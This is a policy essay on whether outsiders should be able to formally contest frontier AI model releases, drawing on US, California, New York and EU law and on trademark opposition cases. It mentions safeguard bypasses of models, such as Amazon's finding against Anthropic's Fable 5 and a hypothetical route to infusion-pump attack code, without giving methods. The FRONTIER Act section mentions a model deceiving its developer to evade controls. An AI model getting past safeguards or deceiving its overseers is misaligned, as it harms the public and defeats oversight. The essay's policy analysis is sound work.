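# Should third parties get a formal window to contest a frontier model release?

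## What would a window to contest a frontier model release be?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current models can do. A small number of companies build these models, and each release affects many people who had no say in it. A contest window would give those people a fixed period to file objections and would require someone to address those objections. Trademark offices, patent offices and environmental agencies run similar procedures. Whether frontier AI should have one depends a good deal on what the right to object would include, which could be anything from access to a web form to the power to stop a launch.

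Suppose a developer announces plans to launch a model in three weeks. Security staff at a hospital network with early access have found that a small change of wording gets past the model's safeguards and produces working attack code for the hospitals' infusion pumps. A rival company thinks the developer's published safety tests are weaker than they look. A university group has run its own biology tests and got more worrying results than the developer reported. All three are third parties, meaning here anyone other than the developer and the body that reviews or decides on the release. They can write to the developer or call a journalist, but can they make anyone answer them or delay the launch?

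### What counts as a release

The most familiar form of release is hosted access. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, and people use it through a chat application or an API, which lets other software send it requests. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can still monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model after release.

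With staged access, the developer lets in selected users first, or keeps different versions for different users. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November 2026, are one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for Mythos through verification programs. OpenAI similarly limits unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The hospital network's finding is a serious objection to a version for the general public, whose safeguards are supposed to block such code. It may be no objection to a version for vetted security teams, who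 want the model partly so they can write attack code to find weaknesses. An objector therefore has to contest a model together with its safeguards and its users.

A developer can also publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of release channel as a safety measure because nobody can revoke an open-weight release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer also cannot monitor or moderate what people do with their copies. Anyone can remove the safety mechanisms and share the modified model without the developer knowing.

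Finally, a company may use a model only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly using highly capable models this way to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. This is hardly a release in the ordinary sense, and it is not deployment under California's frontier AI statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Under that statute, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, alter or copy it, or build it into other programs. The definition also excludes sharing a model mainly so that someone can help develop or evaluate it. A large developer must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces the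 wider problem to product regulation, where duties usually begin when a product enters the market. Internal use mostly lacks the visible signals that a launch gives outsiders. A contest window that opened on the day of a public announcement would not cover internal use, however capable the model.

Even for a public release, it is not obvious which day the window should start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes four dates: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of weights, and the point at which a given kind of user can actually run the model. These dates can coincide or be months apart. OpenAI published the largest weights of its early language model GPT-2 264 days after announcing it. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had their weights published on the day they were announced. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted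 access to Kimi K3 on announcing it and published the weights eleven days later. The accompanying guidance recommended at least 64 accelerators (specialized AI chips), so many people who could download the model could not run it.

If a 30-day window had started at each announcement, GPT-2's would have closed more than seven months before its largest weights came out. Kimi K3's weights would have come out with nineteen days of the window left, and the same-day releases would have left no time to object beforehand. A rule about objections would need to specify which event it applies to, and perhaps treat a later publication of weights as a separate release.

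### Who decides on a release now

For the most part, developers decide whether to release their own frontier models. They test a model and compare the results with thresholds of dangerous capability that they have set themselves. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that companies apply these thresholds in different ways. Some stop the release when a model reaches a threshold, while others require particular safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this self-regulation with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

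California requires disclosure but not approval. Under the statute in AGORA's archive, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. No official has to read the report before the launch. Because the report may come out at the same time as the model, outsiders have no guaranteed time to act on it before release.

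At the federal level, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models are covered, using a classified benchmarking process, and the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order also directs officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, get access to such models where appropriate, so the hospital network could plausibly see the model early. But the order expressly authorizes no mandatory licensing, and it creates no right that any party can enforce against the government, so the hospital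 network could not rely on it in court.

In practice, the government has gone further than that text suggests. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, cites the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after the government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Anthropic's most advanced models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, which it said was at the government's request. On July 8, the administration was reported to have approved a broad launch. The Center is an advocacy group critical of the administration, and "licensing" is its word for an arrangement that the order describes as voluntary. But OpenAI's statement is enough to show that a government request changed who got the model and when.

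Outsiders cannot check the rules behind such requests. The White House finalized the framework in August 2026 without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models it covers and who has access to it as unknowns. Conner also wrote the Center's analysis, so the two pieces are one critic's view. In December, the administration's AI task force met six large AI companies and set a deadline for an external auditor, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Appointing an auditor adds outside review but does not give the hospital network a right to be heard.

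*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketched "release gate regulation", under which a regulator would authorize the deployment of potentially high-risk models based on independent tests, and could first demand more tests or stronger safeguards. Objectors could then contest the regulator's approval. If the developer alone decides, a contest window would have to either oblige the company to hear objections to its decision or create a public decision for people to contest.

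### The parts of an objection procedure

Anyone designing an objection procedure, in any field, has to settle eight matters. One is public notice, which covers how outsiders learn that a release is coming and in how much detail. The hospital network can do little with only a launch date and a list of supported languages. Another is standing, the legal right to bring an objection, which usually depends on having some stake in the outcome. The hospital network has a stake because it owns the pumps and is responsible for the patients attached to them. The university group has expertise but may have no stake, and the rival's stake is commercial, which may not qualify. A third matter, closely tied to standing, is the grounds, or which reasons for objecting count. A rule might admit "this model gives substantial help to attacks on medical devices" and exclude "this model will take our customers".

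The burden of proof determines whether the hospital network must show that the model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe enough. Some procedures also require a threshold showing, a minimum amount of evidence, before a full review begins. The burden may differ if the developer has written a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. An objector could then challenge a specific step in the argument. Ziosi and colleagues caution that methods for building safety cases for frontier AI are still immature and that such a case cannot rule out unknown risks, so a missing step may be harder to spot than a faulty one.

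The window also has a deadline, which can include both a last day to file an objection and a last day to rule on it. The rules determine whether an approved release can go ahead while an objection is pending. An automatic stay blocks the release until the objection is decided. The decision could fall to a unit inside the company, an agency, an expert panel or a court, and the losing side may be able to appeal to someone else.

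These choices depend on one another. A procedure open to everyone may be tolerable if objectors must meet a demanding threshold before their case is heard, but unworkable if any filing stops a launch. So it makes little sense to ask whether third parties should have "a right to object" without saying how strong that right would be.

### Four rights of rising strength

Four versions of the window cover most of the possible designs. In each, an agency responsible for frontier models receives the same objection about the pumps from the hospital network.

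1. A tip line is a channel for reports that the authority is free to ignore. The agency may investigate the pump finding, or may leave it unread while the launch goes ahead.
2. Comment with a duty to answer obliges the authority to give a reasoned reply, though not to change anything. The agency must explain in writing why the pump finding does or does not matter, and the developer can launch on schedule either way.
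3. A petition is a request that the authority must decide and that the objector can take to appeal. The agency must rule on whether the developer has to fix the safeguard, and the hospital network can challenge a refusal before a court, but the launch need not wait.
4. An opposition with an automatic stay halts the release while the objection is pending. As soon as the hospital network files a valid objection, the developer must hold the launch until the agency has ruled.

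California already has something close to a tip line. The Office of Emergency Services must review critical safety incidents that developers report, but under the statute in AGORA's archive, it "may review" those that the public reports. The definition of an incident mostly covers harm that has already happened, such as a death after a loss of control, so a hospital network's worrying test result would probably not qualify if no patient had been injured.

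The largest practical difference is between a petition and an opposition. Under a petition, the model is in use while the agency deliberates, so the objector and the public bear the risk of a slow decision. The automatic stay in an opposition shifts that burden to the developer and everyone waiting for the model, even if the objection turns out to be wrong. An intermediate design could let the agency order a stay in a petition case after a first look at the evidence, so that the agency, rather than the objector, would control the launch date.

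### The general case for contestation

Administrative theory, the study of what makes official power rightful, offers an argument for such rights that does not depend on AI. Abiri (2026) sets it out in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. He draws on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer to argue that having to give reasons disciplines officials and gives reviewers something to test. He also argues that participation matters, citing the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept even a decision that goes against them when they have had a voice, neutral treatment and an explanation they can follow. Abiri adds "a credible second look", which is reconsideration by an impartial body, on short published timelines, with a remedy if the challenge succeeds. He also proposes a public register of appeals and outcomes, and a rule that an official's silence does not count as a refusal.

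Abiri's argument is about legitimacy, which he defines as a widespread belief among those subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. It does not establish that decisions get better. He cites survey research in China which found that legal formalities, without rights guarantees or independent courts, made even online censorship seem more legitimate, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. A contest window could likewise make people more comfortable with releases that are no safer than before. Abiri warns against review that is only for show. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, which the company chartered to review content decisions on its platforms. The board has improved transparency but depends on Meta for data and follow-through. For review to be real, he argues, the company must not control what the reviewer may hear, the reviewer must have guaranteed access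 to the record, and a ruling must visibly lead to a remedy or a change of policy.

Abiri's practical test is whether a person affected by an AI-backed decision can find out how to challenge it and get a prompt, impartial answer. This test suits someone whose benefit claim an AI system has rejected. But a model release doesn't single anyone out, and its effects on any one hospital network are uncertain until somebody misuses the model. The theory is therefore less helpful for deciding who, among the millions of people slightly affected by a release, should be able to have it reviewed.

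Abiri's account helps somewhat in comparing the four rights. A tip line guarantees neither reasons nor reconsideration. Comment with a duty to answer secures a voice and reasons, but the agency that made the decision also writes the reply. A petition with an appeal is the weakest of the four that includes every element Abiri asks for. His account requires a remedy that works, though not an automatic stay as such. For open weights, a working remedy may require such a stay, because a ruling cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

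## How can outsiders challenge a release today?

In June 2026, a warning from one company led the US government to force another company's newest models off the market in about a day. The warning went through no formal channel. American and European law provide some formal channels, and a bill in Congress would add more, but most are tip lines, and none delays a release simply because an outsider objects.

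### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, on June 9. The company considered the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release, so it gave Fable safeguards against cyberattacks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and the government had not objected.

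Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models. Axios heard a different version, in which Amazon called officials that evening specifically to share a report, and at least five other companies also called senior officials then or the next morning.

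On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing an unexplained "national security threat". Shortly after 5 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. The company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. Public access to Fable returned on June 30, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

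Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the finding justified the order. Anthropic described the bypass as narrow and relatively simple, and argued that people could get the same results from other available models. It wrote that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially stop new launches across the industry. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. A source familiar with their thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the problem seriously and either fixing it or pausing access. Amazon said only that governments often ask it, as a large cloud provider, for advice on security risks, and that it keeps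 those discussions private.

Much of this comes from anonymous sources with a stake in the story. In late July, Rasser said it was still unclear what the technical details were and whether anyone independent had validated them. He proposes an agency that could check such a claim within 72 hours.

Jassy's call was formally only a tip that Bessent could have ignored, but it had a stronger effect than an opposition with an automatic stay, because it helped remove a model that people were already using. Rasser objects to a system in which outcomes depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". If the hospital network had made the same discovery, it could have spent the week trying to get someone to return its call.

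The call doesn't deserve all the credit, though. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Officials may have acted so fast partly because they were already inclined to act. The same warning about another company's model might have led only to a request for a patch.

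The people who lost access had even less say than Anthropic, which got a phone call. One customer sued on June 23. The letter's legal basis was doubtful because the government had applied export rules to software that users reach over the internet without receiving a copy. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". But the outage lasted 18 days, and lawsuits usually take longer than that.

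### The executive order and its unpublished framework

The letter went out ten days after Executive Order 14409. The order provides for up to 30 days of early government access, which is formally voluntary, but every developer had now seen what the government could do to a model it was unhappy with.

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 two weeks later shows how the arrangement works in practice. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, the company showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand and told officials which partners would take part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. The administration reportedly cleared an open launch twelve days later.

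An outsider could have had reasons to contest either step. Someone worried about the model might have thought twelve days was too short, while a software company left out of the preview might have wanted to know why its competitor was included. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other's. The worry applies to any administration. People may therefore want to contest a restriction or a selective release, as well as a general release.

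The framework is still secret, so an outsider who wanted to object to a release would not know where to send the objection, what standard it would have to meet, or whether the government had already finished its review. Several senators have written to ask for details. In October, Conner's list of open questions included whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments, some of which run their own testing institutes.

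### What the FRONTIER Act would give outsiders

A bill now before Congress would replace some of this improvisation with rules. Six sponsors, three from each party, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees that day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September 9. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and receive reports, and it would give procedural rights mostly to developers.

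Outsiders would learn about a release from a transparency report, which the developer must publish "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The report must include the release date, the intended uses, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and a way for individuals to contact the developer. The hospital network could use that contact, but the developer would not have to reply, and the report might appear at the same time as the model. Publishing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new report. In a staged release like Kimi K3's, outsiders could therefore get a second notice when the weights came out, although it too might come no earlier than the weights.

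The bill would also set up a confidential mechanism for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. The Under Secretary "shall" review each report from a frontier developer but "may" review one from a member of the public, so most outsiders could submit a report with no guarantee of review. The clause does not limit developers to reporting incidents with their own models. If a rival frontier developer reported an incident at Anthropic, the Under Secretary would apparently have to review the report, but would not have to review an identical one from a hospital.

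A more serious limitation is what counts as an incident. The definition covers four things:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of the model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

None of these covers a weakness in the safeguards that a tester has found but nobody has yet exploited. The bill has a separate mechanism for reporting catastrophic risks, but only large developers may use it, and only for their own models. Amazon's finding in June and the hospital network's finding would therefore have had no obvious place in the formal system.

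#### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. The risk of an attack on infusion pumps across many hospitals might well qualify, but a rival's complaint that the developer's tests were weak would not be enough on its own.

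The Secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary could skip those steps if the danger were too urgent, but would have to explain why in writing. The developer could then apply within 10 days for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time based on a new finding.

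Suppose the Secretary issued a provisional order on July 1. The developer would have until July 11 to ask for a hearing, and if it asked on July 11, the decision would be due by August 10. The provisional order would lapse on August 15 unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued on August 15 would run until November 13, so the model could be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary needed to make a new finding.

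Only the developer can request the hearing. If the order were based on the hospital network's evidence, the network would have no right to attend, see the record or respond when the developer disputed its results. A customer who had built a business on the model and wanted the order lifted would also lack these rights. The bill also doesn't let anyone petition for an order, so the Secretary could receive the pump finding and do nothing without explaining that decision to the network.

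The courts would be of limited help. Except on constitutional grounds, a court could not review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it. An outage like the 18-day one in June could begin and end without ordinary judicial review. The bill does not specify who could challenge a final order in court, so a customer might try. But someone who had asked for an order and received no response would have no order to challenge.

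The procedure would still be a big improvement for developers on what happened in June. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any attempt to bypass it, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions. Measured against the four rights, the developer would get something close to a petition, with a deadline for a decision and an appeal to a court. The outsider who raised the alarm would get a tip line.

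#### Indirect routes

Outsiders could also try to work through an independent verification organization (IVO), a private, government-licensed assessor that very large developers would have to retain. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. It would also have to file a supplementary report if new information undermined its earlier conclusions. The hospital network could send its results to the IVO, hoping to trigger either step. However, the bill doesn't require the IVO to read them, and the Secretary would have to consider a referral but could decline to issue an order.

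State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue developers that broke the transparency rules. Such a suit might force a developer to publish a missing risk assessment, but it would not let a court decide that a properly disclosed model was too dangerous to release.

The bill comes closest to a public right of comment in its rulemaking provisions. The Under Secretary would have to use notice and comment to write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and the licensing rules for IVOs. Under US administrative law, that means publishing a proposal, accepting comments and responding to the significant ones. The university group could argue for stricter biology testing and expect a response. But the process applies to rules for the whole industry, and the comment period might have closed years before a particular model came out.

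The FRONTIER Act would do little for employees, who often know the most about a model before its release. Its two lead sponsors had published a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, that draft had strong whistleblower protections and the FRONTIER Act has none. An employee could use the public mechanism to report an incident but would have no new protection against being fired for it.

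### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 1, 2026. The federal bill copies its public tip line, but SB 53 does more for employees. It protects those who work on catastrophic risk from retaliation if they report a serious danger. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for these reports and update the employee each month on their response. An employee who reported the pump problem could therefore expect some response, but the hospital network could not. Only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties against developers under the law, so an outsider who thinks a company has broken it can only ask that office to act.

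New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, does not take effect until January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Here too, the attorney general brings enforcement cases. More reporting may give outsiders better material for an objection, but the act does not require developers to delay a release to allow for one.

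The FRONTIER Act might override both laws. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois law as targets of that clause. A state might still be able to run a tip line for the public, since that imposes nothing on developers. But if the state could no longer require developers to disclose their tests, the public would have less information to base its reports on.

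### Complaints and alerts under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act offers three routes, all of which came into application on August 2, 2026, under the act's timetable. The broadest is Article 85, which lets any person or organization with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the rules. The complainant does not have to show personal harm. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a reasoned decision or set a deadline for one.

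Outsiders may also complain to the wrong authority. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a national authority may be unable to act on a complaint about the model behind a chatbot. Article 89 allows complaints directly to the AI Office, but only from "downstream providers", the companies and other bodies that build AI systems on top of a model. They must give reasons and identify the facts and provisions at issue. A European hospital network could use this route if it had built its own triage assistant on the model, but not if its staff merely used the developer's chat application. The article does not require the AI Office to rule on a complaint, so even downstream providers have little beyond the right to file one.

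Under Article 90, the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, may issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel need not allege that anyone has broken the law, so it can raise a danger that the rules don't cover. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Persuading the panel may be the university group's most promising route under the act, but the panel could turn down the request, and the Commission could choose not to follow up on an alert.

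European data protection law goes further, giving people what is in effect a right to petition. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can complain to a regulator about how their personal data is handled. They can go to court if the regulator doesn't tell them the complaint's progress or outcome within three months, or to challenge a binding decision that affects them. But the right covers only personal data, so it usually doesn't extend to weak safeguards against cyberattacks.

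### Two attempts to stop an AI product

The best-known early complaint against a frontier model concerned GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14, 2023. On March 30, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit in Washington, asked the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. The center argued that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, and that OpenAI should have to undergo independent assessment before future launches. Anyone can send a complaint to the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, but the agency chooses which ones to pursue.

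In July 2023, The Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a lengthy demand for information about possible harm to consumers. The nonprofit's complaint may have contributed to that, though by then the commission had plenty of other reasons to be interested in the company. The FTC did not order a halt, and OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November. The complaint may have been a modest success as a tip, but it failed to stop a release, and the nonprofit never got a ruling it could appeal.

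In Germany, a consumer organization did get a ruling, and quickly. Meta announced in April 2025 that from May 27 it would train its AI models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, unless they opted out. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction to stop the training. German law lets qualified consumer associations bring such cases in their own name, so the association did not need to find an injured user first.

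The court refused the application on May 23, four days before the training was due to start. After a summary examination, it concluded that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data, to train its AI systems. It considered the steps Meta had taken to reduce the effect on users, including letting them object. It also found no breach of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services.

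The case concerned training data, not the safety of a finished model, but it is the closest of these examples to a petition with a possible stay. The association had standing, and an independent judge could have stopped the training before it began. Filing the application did not itself delay the training, so Meta kept its timetable when the objection failed. The association could also rely on specific legal rules. An applicant who thought a frontier model's safeguards were too weak would need a law that set a standard for them, and disclosure laws such as SB 53 mostly leave that standard to the developer.

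## How does trademark opposition decide who may object?

The consumer association in Cologne could go to court because German law gives qualified associations that right. The wording of US trademark law seems to cover even more objectors. A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies who makes a product. Under the U.S. Code's *Opposition to registration*, "any person who believes that he would be damaged" by its registration may oppose it. But in 2025 an appeals court held that a woman who bought and collected dolls could not oppose a company's attempt to register the name Rapunzel for dolls.

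### From application to appeal

The company, United Trademark Holdings (UTH), applied to register RAPUNZEL in November 2017. An examining attorney at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) checks each application for legal obstacles, such as a name that merely describes the goods. The examiner approved the application, and the office published the mark in its weekly Official Gazette on April 10, 2018. Publication opens a 30-day window for oppositions. Rebecca Curtin, a law professor who collects fairy-tale dolls, filed hers one day before the deadline.

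*Introduction to the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board (TTAB)* (Shaw and Johnson, 2025) explains how someone who needs more time to oppose a trademark can request extensions. Shaw and Johnson were then the acting heads of the Board, whose administrative judges hear oppositions. The first 30 extra days are free on request. Another 60 days cost $200 and require good cause or the applicant's consent. A final 60 days cost $400 and require the applicant's consent or extraordinary circumstances. Including the initial 30 days, the window can last up to 180 days.

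Filing a notice of opposition costs $600 for each class of goods, under the fee schedule that the USPTO (2025) revised that September. In the notice, the opposer briefly states why registration would cause damage and gives the legal grounds. These can include almost any reason the examiner could have used to refuse the mark, and others, such as fraud.

After the applicant answers, the case resembles a lawsuit carried out mostly on paper. In discovery, the two sides exchange documents and written questions and can question witnesses under oath. Each then has 30 days to submit evidence, and the opposer gets 15 more for rebuttal. After written briefs and an optional hearing, a panel of three judges decides. The loser has 63 days to seek review from the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which uses the existing record, or from a federal district court, which can take new evidence.

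An opposition automatically delays registration, but it does not stop the applicant from using the mark, because the Board decides only whether the applicant may register it. UTH claimed to have been using the name since August 2017, before it applied, and Curtin's opposition did not stop it from selling its dolls. The delay still burdens an applicant, which has weaker protection against copycats without a registration and may hesitate to spend heavily on the brand. But that is a much smaller burden than having to stop selling the product.

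### Ritchie and the offended public

For some time, the courts read "any person" broadly. In the 1990s, William Ritchie opposed O.J. Simpson's applications to register O.J. SIMPSON, O.J. and THE JUICE as marks for goods such as figurines and trading cards. Ritchie had no competing business. He described himself as a family man and argued that the marks were scandalous, disparaged his values and made light of domestic violence. The law at the time barred scandalous marks from registration. The Board dismissed his opposition because his interest was no different from the general public's.

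The Federal Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one. In *Ritchie v. Simpson*, Judge Plager (1999) wrote that the constitutional limits on who can sue in federal court don't apply to an agency. An opposer has to believe that registration would cause some damage. The opposer must also meet two requirements that judges had added, a direct personal stake in the outcome (a "real interest") and a reasonable basis for the belief in damage.

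Ritchie met both requirements, at least on the facts he alleged. Plager did not think Ritchie should be disqualified just because millions of people might share his complaint. The Board had once let two women oppose a restaurant slogan they said demeaned women, who make up about half the population. Ritchie had also collected petition signatures from around the country, which suggested his belief was more than a private reaction. Whether a trademark was scandalous depended on public opinion, and officials were not supposed to guess at that, so the office needed members of the public to come forward.

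Judge Pauline Newman dissented. She thought opposition existed because the office's files could not contain every mark in use, so someone with a conflicting interest needed a chance to object. She considered Ritchie a "mere intermeddler". She quoted the Board's warning that people would start opposing trademarks because they disliked a company's hiring policies, political affiliation or environmental record. People who disapproved of Simpson could decline to buy his trading cards.

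The reasonable-belief requirement did keep some people out. In 2007, the same court rejected an opposition to the mark Dykes on Bikes. According to Filewrapper's *Federal Circuit affirms dismissal of opposition proceeding for lack of standing* (2007), nobody disputed that the opposer had a real interest, but he had not shown a reasonable belief that registration would damage him. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on disparaging marks in 2017 and the ban on scandalous marks in 2019, both for violating freedom of speech. Someone in Ritchie's position today could no longer object on those grounds, even with standing.

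### Curtin and the zone of interests

Curtin argued that Rapunzel was the name of a fairy-tale character that had belonged to everyone for centuries, so it could not identify one company's dolls. She expected that registration by UTH would reduce competition, raise prices and lead to fewer new versions of the character. She submitted 432 signatures from people who agreed.

The Board initially let her proceed, relying largely on *Ritchie*, but it reversed itself and dismissed the case in 2023. The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal. In *Curtin v. United Trademark Holdings, Inc.*, Judge Hughes (2025) applied two tests that the Supreme Court had set out in 2014 for false advertising lawsuits. Under the zone-of-interests test, the relevant part of the law must protect the objector's interest. Under the proximate-cause test, the harm must follow closely enough from the registration.

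Curtin failed both requirements. Hughes held that the rules against generic and descriptive marks protect commercial interests, because they stop one seller from monopolizing a word that its competitors need. A rival doll maker could therefore invoke those rules, but a customer such as Curtin could not. Hughes also found her harm too indirect, since registration would have to discourage other doll makers before it could affect the prices or choices available to her. She had offered general economic theory rather than evidence about the doll market.

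UTH wanted a rule that every opposer needs a commercial interest, but the USPTO advised against one in its own brief, and the court did not adopt it. Hughes agreed that the protected interest depends on the ground for objecting. For instance, the law also forbids registering a government's flag as a trademark, and someone with no business at stake might be able to object on that ground. Hughes distinguished *Ritchie* in the same way, since the ban on disparaging marks had protected people's beliefs and reputations rather than their sales. A commercial objector also does not need to own a rival trademark. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Reverses TTAB Ruling on Standing for Petition to Cancel* (2020) reported that, in a 2020 case about condoms sold as NAKED, the court let a company challenge a registration even if it had signed away its own rights in the name.

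The *Curtin* ruling is odd in one respect. As the law professor Dennis Crouch (2025) observed, all modern theories treat consumer protection as a primary purpose of trademark law. Hughes answered that the law can protect consumers through competitors, who have the motive to object. That works if a competitor objects and sees the case through. But the parties can settle on almost any terms, so a rival doll maker could drop its opposition in return for permission to sell its own Rapunzel dolls. That would leave Curtin with two sellers to choose from when there might have been ten.

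Curtin's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Stringham, Barlow and colleagues, 2025) that the Federal Circuit had confused agencies with courts. They wrote that three other federal appeals courts had held that judge-made limits on lawsuits do not govern who may take part in agency proceedings. The justices asked for a response to the petition, then declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in Rapunzel Trademark Case* (2026). The denial leaves the ruling in force without endorsing its reasoning.

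A standing test is partly meant to save time by turning weak objectors away early. In this case the argument over standing lasted almost eight years, and neither the Board nor the courts ever decided whether Rapunzel could be a trademark for dolls.

### Objecting without a personal stake

Curtin could have sent the USPTO a letter of protest, a cheaper option that lets anyone put evidence against a pending application in front of the examiner. A letter costs $150, up from $50 before 2025. The USPTO's *Letter of protest practice tip* lists descriptive and generic names among the accepted grounds, so Curtin's main arguments would have qualified.

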